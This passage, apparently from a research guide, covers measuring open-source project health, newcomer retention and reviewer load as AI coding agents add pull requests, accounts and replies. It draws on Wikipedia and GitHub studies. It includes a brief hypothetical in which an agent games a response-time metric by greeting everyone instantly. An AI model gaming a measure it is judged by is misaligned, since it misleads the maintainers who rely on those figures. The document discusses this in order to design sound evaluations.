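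Experts can agree that a community health metric is relevant without anyone having checked that it changes with the condition it is named for. *Building a Method* (2026), an account of how a team evaluated public funding for open source, explains that the team relied on CHAOSS's work in defining metrics to achieve construct validity. The team also talked to CHAOSS members and the funded projects. This is a sensible way to choose relevant metrics, but it doesn't by itself show that they measure health.

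### Testing a stability index

In 2025 Destefanis and colleagues proposed a Composite Stability Index, which combines four aspects of a project's activity into one score:

score = 0.30 × commits + 0.25 × issues + 0.25 × pull requests + 0.20 × engagement

Each component ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 − |x − μ| / σ, where x is the project's value, μ a target and σ a tolerance. A value that misses the target by more than the tolerance, in either direction, scores zero. The proposers set the targets from their own experience.

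*An Empirical Validation of Open Source Repository Stability Metrics* (Adejumo and Johnson, 2025) tested the index on five years of data from 100 GitHub projects. Each project was at least ten years old, still accepted contributions, and had more than 10,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and 9,000 forks (copies). Almost none met the original thresholds. Only two had steady enough daily commits. None of the 90 projects that used GitHub's issue tracker reached the required issue-resolution rate, and none of the 100 reached the required merge rate. On engagement, 86 passed the minimum activity ratio, but only three scored above zero, because the others had more discussion than the target range allowed.

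Adejumo and Johnson trace the issue failures partly to the formula's denominator, which includes every issue ever reported. The formula also divides the closure rate by one plus the average resolution time. If that time is in days, a project that closed every issue in an average of 14 days, the longest the index permits, would score 1/15, or about 0.07, which is below the threshold of 0.30.

They then changed the calculations, using weekly commits, medians instead of averages, and totals from the same five years. More projects passed: 29 on commits, 22 of 90 on issues and 34 on pull requests. Finally, they based new targets and tolerances on the projects that had passed. The engagement target rose from 0.35 to about 3.7.

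Adejumo and Johnson calibrated their score more than they validated it, since the new thresholds describe the same projects that produced them. The sample contained no failed projects, so the study could not test whether the score separates healthy projects from dying ones. The two also write that engagement declines several months before developers leave, but their results include no analysis of departures. Their practical advice to use medians instead of averages is still useful. Only three projects had an average issue resolution time within 14 days, while 64 had a median within 14 days, because a few issues that stay open for years can dominate an average.

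### Predicting abandonment and detecting change

Other researchers have tested prediction directly, usually with survival analysis. This method from medicine estimates how long subjects last and accounts for those still alive when the study ends. Robinson, Koulecar and colleagues (2022) replicated an earlier study of this kind in *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects*. Projects were more likely to survive if they published major releases, used several hosting services, had large teams and made frequent revisions.

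The result for revisions is partly circular, because the study also used revisions to decide whether a project had survived. Much of this work has the same problem. *Is this GitHub Project Maintained?* (2020) measures a project's lifetime from its first commit to its last. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) counts a project as inactive after six months without commits, and earlier studies reviewed in *Beyond the Grave* (2026) used one or two years. A project without recent commits may be finished, like the typesetting program TeX, or between maintainers. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) surveyed people who had taken over abandoned projects, most of whom knew about the risk of abandonment when they began contributing.

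Popularity is another candidate metric. *Revealing the value of Repository Centrality in lifespan prediction* (2024) fits models that predict a project's remaining life from its commits, its stars and its position in the network of users and the projects they star. But people can buy stars, and Nesbitt cites research that identified around six million suspected fake stars on GitHub between 2019 and 2024.

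So activity metrics are somewhat useful for predicting whether commits will continue over several years. But someone assessing an agent usually has only months, and wants to know whether people will stay. These studies of whole projects don't show that a metric can predict that.

Evidence on sensitivity is scarcer. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) estimated the effect of German public funding on four projects by comparing them with weighted mixes of similar unfunded ones. Commits, pull requests and new issues rose. The numbers of contributors, releases and closed issues did not change significantly, even though the contract for curl, one of the four, was partly for working through 122 known bugs. Domenech Burin, who works for the funding agency, suggests that the money produced more work without attracting more people. Some of the metrics may instead be too insensitive to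 detect a change in so small a sample. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an independent record of what changed, such as interviews with the maintainers.

### How agents change what the metrics mean

CHAOSS wrote most of its metric definitions between about 2018 and 2023, when a pull request usually meant that somebody had spent an afternoon on it. Nesbitt (2026) reviews the catalog in *chaoss metrics in 2026* and argues that event counts used to be informative because producing an event took a person effort. Agents have removed most of that effort for people who submit work, but not for people who review it.

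The acceptance ratio is the share of pull requests that maintainers merge. CHAOSS originally framed a falling ratio as a sign that a project was becoming less welcoming. But when many poor AI-written pull requests arrive, the ratio can fall because maintainers are rejecting them, or stay high because maintainers are merging them without review. Suppose people open 40 pull requests a month and maintainers merge 30, or 75 percent. Agents then add 160, of which maintainers merge 16. The project's overall ratio drops to 23 percent, even though maintainers still merge 75 percent of the pull requests from people.

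Response times can rise or fall without any change in how hard maintainers work. If a project goes from 20 issues a month to 200, the typical wait will grow. If it installs a bot that comments on every new issue, the time to first response falls to seconds. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found that the median wait for the first AI review was 1.2 minutes when one AI product reviewed another's pull requests, and 4.7 minutes when the same product did both. In its definitions, CHAOSS tells users to leave out bot responses, but that works only if the bots are labeled, and many agents post from ordinary accounts.

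A count of new contributors is accurate only if each new account belongs to a new person. One operator can run many agents, each with its own account, making the project seem to have attracted many new people. CHAOSS's conversion rate, the share of first-time contributors who come back, then depends partly on how many of those contributors are people.

Measures of absence have the opposite weakness. The contributor absence factor is the smallest number of contributors who together made half of the contributions. It equals one for a project with a single busy maintainer, and it still equals one if that maintainer left eighteen months ago and software merges changes with their credentials. A count of inactive contributors also misses the departure, because the maintainer is still recorded as the person who merged each change. An agent that commits once a month would prevent a project from being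 classed as abandoned under the six-month, one-year and two-year rules in the abandonment studies.

Nesbitt reasons from the definitions and from experience, but doesn't measure how often these errors occur. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues also list the distortion of community metrics by automated replies as an anticipated problem that still needs evidence. The argument is strong enough to rule out using these metrics unfiltered in a trial, but not to estimate how far off a particular dashboard is.

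Nesbitt expects surveys and direct measurements of the code to hold up better. Maintainers report their own experience in a survey, and a list of the other software a project depends on is the same whoever wrote the code. Neither method uses an event as evidence of a person's effort. But a survey of current members misses people who have left, unless the evaluator writes to them as well. Nesbitt also counts test coverage, the share of the code that automated tests run, among the sturdier metrics. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues are more doubtful, because AI-written tests may run the code without checking the behavior the developer cared about. Coverage may therefore be a less reliable sign of quality than it used to be.

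### Telling agents' work from people's

All of this would be easier to correct if every event recorded who was behind it. A project that tests its own agent can require it to use a dedicated account. For everyone else's agents, researchers rely on four kinds of traces:

| Trace | What it identifies | Why it can be wrong | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch name, such as one beginning "codex/" | A pull request | Contributors can choose any name, and other automation uses these prefixes too | Agents that use ordinary names or commit directly |
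| Commit trailer, a line crediting an AI co-author | A commit | Anyone can write or copy the line | Tools with the credit turned off |
| Account type or a known agent account | Everything the account does | Rarely wrong if the match is exact | Agents that work through a person's account |
| Configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md | A project where someone set up an agent | The file may be unused or meant for people | Which contributions the agent made |

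*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), a census of more than 180 million repositories, is the broadest test of these methods. Khosravani and Mockus sampled the items each method flagged and labeled 495 by hand. Matches on known accounts were correct in all 92 cases in each of two snapshots, from October 2025 and April 2026. Matches on commit message text were correct 75 percent of the time in the first snapshot and 90.5 percent in the second. Of 50 configuration files, 46 were genuine. Matches on author names were correct 79 and 87 percent of the time, and some of the false matches were people named Claude.

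The account search was the most accurate method, but it also missed the most commits. In the October 2025 snapshot, it found 28,154 commits by the coding agent Claude Code, or 3.3 percent of the 850,157 found by all methods combined. Even if a quarter of the commits found through messages were errors, the account search would have undercounted by a factor of more than 20. The combined figure is a minimum, because an unknown number of agent commits leave no trace.

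The data source researchers use also determines which agents they see. Khosravani and Mockus compared their census with AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests. AIDev had 814,522 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 5,137 from Claude Code, but the census had only 843 Codex commits. Much of Codex's work reaches a project through merges that combine several commits into one and drop the agent's name. Configuration files are a weaker sign of use, since only 63.6 percent of the 21,078 projects with files for Claude also had commits that named it.

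Researchers disagree about whether a branch name is enough to identify an agent's pull request. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb never treat it as sufficient, and therefore set aside over a third of their 4.6 million candidate pull requests. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, accept branch names and labels, and found only one false match among the 398 pull requests they checked. However, they drew that sample from projects that already showed other signs of agents, where a match was more likely to be right. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, in a sample of pull requests identified only by the prefix "claude/", GitHub's ordinary automation had made all the commits in 18.4 percent. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb avoid such errors, but probably exclude many pull requests that agents did make.

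Trailers are easy to fake because, as *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out, nothing authenticates them. They are also easy to remove. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40 percent of projects with some sign of an agent had no such sign in their commits. About 20 percent of projects with agent configuration files kept all of those files out of the shared code.

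Estimates depend heavily on the choice of signals. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk looked for two signals in 15 large projects and found declared AI involvement in under 1 percent of commits in the first half of 2026. Nesbitt (2026), in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages*, looked for four signals in 5,682 repositories over the same months and found 4.13 percent. The projects also differed, so the extra signals may explain only part of the gap.

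Software can also look for habits of style. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) describes a classifier that identified which of five agents had submitted a pull request, scoring 97.2 percent on a measure that penalizes both false matches and misses. Telling Codex from Copilot is a different task from telling an agent from a person, and the classifier has not yet been validated on agent-written code that people submit as their own.

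Activity that isn't labeled as an agent's is a poor proxy for human work, especially in young projects. In *Agentic Very Much!*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found traces of agents in 72 percent of projects created after late August 2025, compared with 26 percent of older ones, and strong signs that they had missed some agent activity.

### A procedure for using health metrics

1. Label a random sample by hand before the trial, and include items that the detection method did not flag. Two people should label each item separately and be free to answer "unsure". In the *Agentic Much?* audit, the two labelers initially disagreed on 10 percent of commits. Suppose a method flags 300 of 1,000 pull requests. The labelers check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones, and find that agents wrote 95 and 20 of them respectively. The project then has about 285 + 140 = 425 agent pull requests, and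 the method catches two-thirds of them. Contributors should be able to see and dispute their own labels, since people have already had their own writing mistaken for AI's.

2. Repeat the audit during the trial. Tools change their habits, and search patterns can simply be wrong. Khosravani and Mockus's first pattern for the coding tool Replit matched four commits in one snapshot, and the corrected pattern matched 312,705. If detection improves halfway through a trial, human activity will appear to fall.

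3. Report every metric separately for people, agents and unclear cases. If 50 new accounts include 30 people, 10 agents and 10 that nobody can classify, the project gained between 30 and 40 human newcomers. For response times, separate the repliers too, so that the main figure is how long a person waited to hear from another person.

4. Put counts beside shares. If newcomers open 20 of 100 pull requests and an agent then adds 100 more, their share halves though none of them has left. If newcomers' pull requests drop to 15 while the total drops to 60, their share rises to 25 percent although the project is losing them.

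5. Never reward the agent for the metric used to judge it. An agent that earns autonomy by shortening response times can do so by greeting everyone instantly. The same applies to its operator, who may adjust the agent until the number improves. If the project wants faster replies, it can set that as the agent's goal and judge the agent on something else, such as whether newcomers come back and what they say about the help they received.

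## Measuring whether newcomers arrive and stay

An evaluator can use the dates in a project's records to check whether newcomers come back, after defining "newcomer" and "coming back." The evaluator should write them down before the agent starts work, because slightly different definitions can make the same records show either a rise or a fall in how many newcomers return.

### Forming the cohorts

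In a software project, the simplest starting point is a person's first pull request, whether or not a maintainer accepts it. Someone who opens three pull requests in one sitting should not count as having come back. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012), a study of Wikipedia newcomers, therefore grouped edits less than an hour apart into sessions and measured time from the end of the first session. A project can group pull requests in the same way.

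A newcomer to one project may have years of experience in others. Evaluators can keep such people in the data but should record their experience, because they probably need less help and may react differently to an agent.

The evaluator then uses hand-checked labels to remove agents, and also removes accounts that came to send spam or do damage. The people judging good faith should see only each account's first contribution, without its date or the project's response. Otherwise they might treat a closed pull request as a sign of bad faith and discard newcomers whom an agent had wrongly rejected.

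Each contributor belongs permanently to the cohort of the month in which they first contributed. Someone who starts in March and returns in August is a retained member of the March cohort. A monthly count of active contributors can't show whether newcomers stay, because new arrivals can make up for people who have left.

A longer return window counts more of the newcomers who come back, but it delays the result. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2023) used two weeks. In older data from Czech Wikipedia, 22.2 percent of people who edited within a day of registering came back on another day within two weeks, and 24.5 percent did within four. Contributors to a software library may have a reason to return only every few months, so two weeks would probably miss many of them. A project can try several windows on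 cohorts from before the agent arrived and pick the shortest one after which few more people return.

Warncke-Wang and colleagues counted only edits that nobody had undone within 48 hours. This rule is risky if the agent reviews contributions, because a strict agent could lower measured retention by rejecting the work of people who had returned. Counting any good-faith return and reporting acceptance separately is safer.

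### People whose window is still open

The project can calculate retention only for newcomers who have had the full window in which to return. If the window is six months and the records end on June 30, those are the people who joined by the end of December. Counting later newcomers as lost would make retention appear to fall at the end of every chart.

A survival curve makes use of the incomplete records too. It shows the estimated share of newcomers still active at each point after their first contribution. Volunteers seldom announce that they are leaving, so the evaluator needs a rule, such as treating people as gone once they have been silent for 60 days. The curve then multiplies together the share who stayed at each step:

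S(t) = product of (1 − d / n) over all departure times up to t

Here d is the number who leave at a given time, and n is the number who were still active and under observation just before it.

Suppose 20 newcomers joined over several months. Ten never contributed again, so they count as gone at month two. The records of two others then end while they are still active, because they joined late. Of the other eight, two leave at month four, and one more person's records end. Of the remaining five, one leaves at month six.

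| Months since first contribution | Active and under observation | Leave | Share who stay at this step | Estimated share still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10/20 | 50% |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 30% |

Treating the three people with incomplete records as lost would give 4 out of 20, or 20 percent. Leaving them out would give 4 out of 17, or about 24 percent. Both figures are too low because they omit the time those three people are known to have stayed.

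The method assumes that people with incomplete records would have behaved like those the project observed for longer. That assumption fails if the agent gained a new permission in the last two months, since the latest newcomers would have had a different experience. People who joined before such a change need a separate curve from those who joined after it.

### Arrival, acceptance and return

A project can lose newcomers at any of three points, so it needs separate figures for how many people make a first contribution, how many get one accepted and how many return. *Accept, decline, postpone* (Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker, 2014) found that newcomers' success at creating articles on English Wikipedia dropped sharply in early 2011. The share of new editors who tried to create a page had hardly changed, so a count of arrivals would have missed the problem. More newcomers were starting to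 write drafts that someone had to review before publication, and 29.4 percent of the drafts that were at least a year old had never reached a reviewer.

Acceptance also needs a time limit, since someone may remove a contribution later. Schneider and Gelley's team counted an article as successful if it stayed in the encyclopedia for 30 days, because 87.3 percent of removals happened within that time. The software equivalent would be a change that maintainers merge and do not revert within a month.

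Retention should be measured as a share of everyone who arrived, not only of those who got something accepted. Suppose 40 people open a first pull request, maintainers merge 20, and 10 of those 20 people return. An agent then starts helping newcomers fix their mistakes. Of the next 40 people, 30 get a change merged and 12 of them return. Retention among all arrivals has risen from 25 to 30 percent, but retention among accepted newcomers has fallen from 50 to 40 percent, only because the agent helped some less committed people get accepted.

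### How Wikipedia lost its newcomers

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia began to fall after March 2007, when it stood at 56,400. Halfaker and colleagues asked whether newcomers had become worse or Wikipedia had started to treat good newcomers worse. An evaluator who finds that retention dropped after an agent arrived faces the same question.

Researchers drew a random sample of 100 Wikipedia newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three Wikipedia volunteers read the edits from each newcomer's first session, using a tool that hid the edits' dates so that opinions about how newcomers used to be wouldn't influence the ratings. The raters sorted people into four groups: vandals, people doing damage for fun, people who tried but didn't succeed, and people who made valuable contributions.

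The raters often disagreed about the exact group, so the analysis combined the last two into "desirable" newcomers and the others into undesirable ones. With this simpler division, 93.6 percent of the ratings in a shared set of 100 newcomers agreed with the majority. The analysis counted a newcomer as surviving if they made an edit between two and six months after their first session. The upper limit gave people who joined in 2003 the same amount of time to return as people who joined in 2010.

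The quality of newcomers did fall, but too early to explain the decline. The share of newcomers who were desirable fell from 92.2 percent in early 2005 to 79.8 percent in early 2006, then stayed fairly steady. Wikipedia's treatment of newcomers then changed. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted (undone) in their first session rose from 6.1 to 18.2 percent. Within that year, their survival rate fell from 25.6 to 11.7 percent, and it did not recover.

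These percentages come from small groups. About 80 of the 100 newcomers in each half-year were desirable, so the number of survivors fell from about 21 to about 9. The 95 percent interval for the drop is roughly 2 to 26 percentage points. Survival stayed low afterward, which is better evidence of a real decline than the size of the drop in that one year.

### Who answers a rejected newcomer

Meanwhile, Wikipedia's volunteers adopted faster ways to remove bad edits. Huggle is a program that presents suspicious edits one after another and lets a person reject each with a click. Twinkle adds buttons to Wikipedia's ordinary pages. Some bots revert vandalism without human involvement. The share of reverts of desirable newcomers' edits that such tools accounted for rose from zero in 2006 to 40 percent by 2010.

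Wikipedia's customs encourage editors whose changes are reverted to discuss them on the article's talk page. Halfaker and colleagues looked for newcomers who did so within seven days of a revert and checked whether the established editor who had reverted them replied there within the next seven. Editors who reverted with the tool Huggle replied 7 percent of the time on average, and those who used another tool, Twinkle, replied 53 percent of the time. Editors who reverted by hand replied 56 percent of the time in 2010, down from 67 percent in 2005. None of the major bots could reply, but 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion after a bot reverted them.

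A person makes the decision in both Huggle and Twinkle, so automation alone can't explain the gap in reply rates. Huggle's design may encourage people to move straight on to the next edit, or it may attract volunteers who don't like to stop and talk. Either way, the reply rate is a useful measure for agents too. When an agent rejects a newcomer's work and the newcomer responds, an evaluator can record whether a person ever answers.

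### Did the tools drive newcomers away?

Halfaker and colleagues used logistic regression, a method that estimates how each circumstance changes the odds of survival when the others stay the same. Among 1,708 desirable newcomers, a revert in the first session had a coefficient of −0.50. Raising e to that power gives an odds ratio of about 0.61, so the odds of survival were 39 percent lower. If the revert came from a tool, the model added a further −2.16, with a standard error of 1.086:

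odds ratio = e^(−2.16) ≈ 0.12

95% interval = e^(−2.16 ± 1.96 × 1.086) ≈ 0.01 to 0.97

The interval is extremely wide. If 20 out of 100 newcomers stay after a revert by hand, the best estimate is that about 3 would stay after a revert by a tool, but the interval runs from fewer than 1 to about 19. The result is only just statistically significant and gives almost no information about the size of the effect.

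A second model, of 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, gives a more precise odds ratio of 0.51 for tool reverts, with an interval of about 0.45 to 0.58. But that sample includes vandals, who are likely to receive tool reverts and have little reason to stay.

Even the model of desirable newcomers doesn't account for how bad each edit was. It counts people who were trying but not succeeding as desirable, and the tools may have flagged the weakest of their edits, so these newcomers might have left anyway. Most tool rejections also came from programs like Huggle, in which a person decided whether to reject the edit, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of autonomous software.

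The model includes a variable for whether a newcomer received a message from another editor during the first two months, and receiving one is associated with better survival. But newcomers who keep editing have more chances to receive messages, so staying may lead to messages as well as result from them. An evaluator who reuses the model should include only facts settled before the newcomer had a chance to leave.

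The rise in first-session reverts is also too small to explain most of the decline. If every desirable newcomer whose edit was reverted had left for good, and all the others had survived at the early 2006 rate, overall survival would have fallen from 25.6 percent to about 22 percent. It actually fell to 11.7 percent. Deleted articles and later reverts may account for more of the drop. In the regression, survival also fell over the years for reasons other than rejection in the first session. Halfaker and colleagues say that the community's reactions caused the decline "at least in part", and their evidence supports that claim better than it supports blaming the tools.

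### The replication on Wikia

English Wikipedia's decline coincided with the rise of Facebook and smartphones, which might have drawn volunteers away. To test such explanations, *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, 2018) repeated much of the analysis on Wikia, which hosts wikis on subjects such as video games and television shows. The study covered 769 wikis, according to the Community Data Science Collective's summary, *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018). Because the wikis began in different years, the researchers could separate the effects of a wiki's age from those of the calendar date.

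The average wiki's number of active contributors grew for three or four years and then fell. Newcomers were less likely to stay as a wiki grew older, or if someone reverted their edits in their first session. The estimated link between reverts and staying was very close to Wikipedia's. Reverts were much rarer on Wikia than on Wikipedia, though, and followed a different pattern, rising in a wiki's first year, leveling off, and rising again in the fourth.

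TeBlunthuis and colleagues could not repeat the parts of the study that matter most for judging an agent:

- They did not rate newcomers' good faith, because they didn't know many of the wikis' subjects or languages.
- They had no data on deleted pages.
- Tools like Huggle were either very rare on Wikia or left no visible trace, so only reverts by bots counted as tool reverts.
- Bots reverted too few newcomers to show whether a bot's revert was worse than a person's.
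- They did not test whether people who used tools were less likely to reply.

The replication therefore supports a link between rejection and leaving, but not the claim that automated rejection is worse. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also warn against causal conclusions, because their data are observational.

In later work covered by the University of Washington (2025), Hill's team found that successful sites of many kinds, including open-source software, tend to grow steeply and then start to decline gradually after five to seven years. A project of that age might therefore lose newcomers during an agent's trial even if the agent did nothing.

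### The Teahouse

Experiments give better evidence about what makes newcomers stay. The best-known is about the Teahouse, a forum on English Wikipedia where experienced volunteers answer beginners' questions politely and without jargon. *Tea & Sympathy*, by Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, describes its 2012 pilot. Volunteers sent 7,339 invitations that the team could track, and 4.5 percent of the recipients responded.

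The pilot compared 252 new editors who visited the Teahouse with 260 who received an invitation and kept editing but did not visit. Visitors edited in an average of 7.62 different weeks, and the others in 5.37. But people who accept an invitation to a friendly forum may already be more sociable or committed. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing their finding that visitors took part in more discussions, and the same caveat applies to how long visitors stayed.

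Comparing newcomers who use a feature with those who don't can be misleading. The MoodBar feature let new Wikipedia editors send feedback about their experience. *MoodBar* (2014) reports that the retention rate was 707 percent higher among people who sent feedback and got a useful response than among people who sent none. But there was only a small difference between everyone who registered while MoodBar was available and everyone who registered just before or after. Few people had used the feature, and those who did were probably unusually keen.

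The Teahouse's later evaluation avoided this problem by choosing at random whom to invite. Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015) describes a sample of 14,766 people who had registered within the previous 48 hours and made at least five edits, without being blocked or seriously warned. On each of 71 days, the researchers randomly chose 50 people not to invite. After screening, the sample included 3,092 people who received no invitation and 11,674 who received one from a bot. The researchers compared everyone in the two groups, whether or not they had visited the Teahouse.

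The researchers planned to compare survival in three periods (three to four weeks, one to two months, and two to six months), counting people who made at least one edit and, separately, at least five. Invited people were significantly more likely to make at least one edit in the earliest period (p = 0.048) and at least five in the latest (p = 0.031). Both were relative increases of more than 10 percent. Invited people also had higher survival in three of the other comparisons, but those differences were not significant.

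If the invitation had no effect and the six tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 about 26 percent of the time. The tests overlap, so the true chance is somewhat lower, but neither result is strong evidence of an effect. Morgan and Halfaker (2018) nevertheless concluded in *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention* that invitations improved both short-term and long-term survival.

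A larger experiment on French Wikipedia casts some doubt on that conclusion. Matias, Kamin and colleagues registered their plan in advance and tested welcome messages on 57,084 new accounts. *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention* (Bayer, 2021) reports that the messages had no significant effect on whether people edited within a week. Offering personal help from a mentor made no difference either. Matias and colleagues suggest that the Teahouse result might have been a false positive, though they note that the Teahouse experiment tested a different kind of message. The Teahouse also invited only people who had already made five edits, while the French experiment included new accounts in general.

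Other attempts have mostly failed to improve retention. The Wikipedia Adventure was a game that taught people how to edit. *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia*, from the Community Data Science Collective, describes an experiment in which researchers invited 1,751 of 1,967 new editors to play, and 386 completed at least part of the game. Players liked it, but it did not significantly change how much newcomers contributed. Warncke-Wang and colleagues studied the Newcomer Homepage, which suggests easy tasks and offers a mentor, on 27 Wikipedias. It led slightly more people to make a first edit but had no detectable effect on whether they returned, and the suggested tasks largely replaced edits that people would have made anyway.

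These results suggest that the evaluator of an agent that offers help should compare everyone who could have used the agent with similar people who could not, instead of comparing users with non-users. They also suggest that a rise in first contributions is weak evidence that more people will stay.

Sometimes an existing system already includes random assignment that can be used to measure an effect. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) studies a program that assigns each newcomer a mentor at random. Some mentors reply more reliably than others, so the assignment affects how likely a newcomer is to get a reply. The study uses these differences to estimate how a reply affects the likelihood that a newcomer edits an article in the following 14 days, and whether the effect depends on what the newcomer asked. An agent that explains how to add a citation may help some newcomers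 but not those who want to know what to work on.

### Better rejection messages

*Not Good Enough, but Try Again!*, a paper by Aleksi Aaltonen and Sunil Wattal in *Management Science*, examines newcomers whose first question was rejected by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. To study the effect of a rejection's wording, Aaltonen and Wattal used an abrupt change in how the site communicated rejections, and they also showed potential users different messages in a survey. According to Temple University's *If at first you don't succeed, try, try again?* (2025), messages that better explained the reason for a rejection raised retention by about 21.7 percentage points.

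This effect is so large that adding it to the 11.7 percent survival rate of Wikipedia's desirable newcomers in early 2007 would almost triple that rate, although the two sites and their measures of retention differ too much for a direct comparison. An abrupt change is also weaker evidence than random assignment, because other things that affect newcomers may change at about the same time. A project that tries clearer messages should not expect a gain of this size.

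The best wording may also differ between newcomers. In *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?*, Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues (2012) rewrote the standard warnings Wikipedia sends when it rejects someone's edits, and found that the most effective version depended on what had motivated the recipient to join. A project that tests several wordings should therefore have its agent choose between them at random, so that each reaches a similar mix of newcomers, and compare how many people return after each one.

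## Measuring the load on reviewers

Newcomers can get a clear answer only if somebody has time to write one, so a trial also has to measure what the agent costs reviewers. Review load is the human time that submissions demand from reviewers, set against the time those reviewers have. People often judge it by whichever number is easiest to find, but it takes four measures to see what is happening:

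| What to measure | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of submissions | Count new pull requests in the project's records, separately for people and agents | One may take a minute to reject and another a day to review |
| Human minutes per submission | Have reviewers keep a time diary for a random sample of pull requests | Reviewers forget, round off, or stop writing in busy weeks |
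| Waiting time | Find in the records when a person first responded and when a maintainer decided | Waits can shorten because reviewers are looking less closely |
| Spread among reviewers | Count reviews per person, and survey reviewers about work the records miss | The average can look fine while one person has far too much to do |

A time diary can be as simple as picking pull requests at random as they arrive and having whoever handles each one record the minutes spent on it, including any spent reading it before closing it without comment. The diaries should start before the agent does. Load should be measured with the mean, although medians suit waiting times. If nine of ten reviews take 10 minutes each and the other takes five hours, the median is 10 minutes, but the reviewers have spent 6.5 hours, or 39 minutes per pull request.

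Project records don't show how much time reviewers have, so the evaluator has to use a short survey. Once a week or month, the evaluator can ask each reviewer how many hours they had for reviewing and what they put off. The answers will be rough, especially from volunteers who review in spare moments, but they are still useful because ten extra pull requests a week may be trivial for one project and too many for another, depending on how much time its reviewers have.

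### A worked example

Suppose a project's reviewers have a combined 20 hours a week for reviewing. People submit 25 pull requests a week, and each takes 40 minutes to review, for a total of 16.7 hours. The project then lets an agent submit ten a week. These take 30 minutes each, so they add 5 hours. The reviewers now have 21.7 hours of work a week and time for 20, so the backlog grows by 1.7 hours a week. After 12 weeks it reaches 20 hours, a full week of reviewing.

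Each of the agent's pull requests takes less time to review than a person's, so comparing only review minutes would favor the agent. The backlog would also stop growing if people sent three fewer pull requests a week. Reviewers' figures would then look healthy because contributors had left, which is a reason to read them alongside the number of newcomers.

Review waits lengthen well before the work exceeds the available time. When reviewers run out of pull requests in a quiet week, they do something else, and they can't save those hours for a busy week. They can catch up only by using their spare time. Without the agent, the reviewers in the example have 3.3 spare hours a week, so they can clear a sudden 10 hours of extra work in three weeks. If the agent submits five pull requests a week, they have only 50 spare minutes a week, and the same 10 hours takes them 12 weeks.

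A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

average wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of reviewers' time that the work uses. With no agent, u is 0.83 and the wait is 40 minutes × 5, or 3.3 hours of reviewing time. At 20 hours of reviewing a week, that is about 1.2 days.

| Agent pull requests per week | Hours of review needed | Share of reviewers' time | Average wait |
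|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 | 83% | 1.2 days |
| 2 | 17.7 | 88% | 1.7 days |
| 5 | 19.2 | 96% | 5.1 days |
| 6 | 19.7 | 98% | 13 days |
| 10 | 21.7 | 108% | Keeps growing |

The formula assumes that pull requests arrive at random, that review times vary widely, and that reviewers share one queue and take the oldest item first. Few projects work quite like that, so the exact waits matter less than how steeply they rise with load. A trial in which the agent submits two pull requests a week could go smoothly and still give a poor idea of what would happen with six.

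A project can protect people from most of the delay by reviewing their work first. Most of the delay would then fall on the agent's pull requests, and a cap on how many it may have open would keep them from piling up. A single average wait for people's and the agent's pull requests would make this arrangement look like a failure.

### Counting submissions

An agent lets one person submit far more than before. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that one developer submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, compared with 176 human-written ones over three years.

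Maintainers call low-quality generated work "AI slop". Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop in a title or label. They read the 1,959 matches and removed 173 false ones, leaving 1,786 from 76 projects. People opened 13 of these in September 2025, 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, and the number stayed above 320 in June and July.

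The other 9,924 projects may have had trouble too, since their maintainers may use different words or close bad pull requests without marking them. Raskin and colleagues therefore treat their count as a minimum. The rise may also partly reflect the spread of the term, which became a community meme. The problem is very uneven across projects. Half of the 76 had fewer than five flagged pull requests, while Hugging Face's Transformers, a library of AI models, had 454 and Click, a tool for building command-line programs, had 291.

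Only 11 of the flagged pull requests were merged. Another 1,748 were closed without being merged, half of them within about six hours. Maintainers closed about 90 percent of these, and bots and the submitters closed the rest. The typical one had a single comment, counting those by bots. This could mean that slop takes reviewers little time, but the records don't include how long anyone spent reading. The 454 pull requests to Transformers would have taken 38 hours to review at 5 minutes each, or 151 hours at 20 minutes each.

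The reasons maintainers gave suggest that review time varied a lot. In 42 cases they said the code failed to build, which an automatic check can reveal quickly. In 64 they found that the change didn't fix the problem, and discovering that can take as long as a full review. Two-thirds of the flagged pull requests linked to an issue, so many would have looked at first like work the project wanted.

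Maintainers often gave no reason. Raskin and colleagues think fatigue may explain this, though some projects may have a policy of not replying, or may discuss such cases in private. An evaluator could find out by asking the maintainers.

### Minutes, comments and elapsed time

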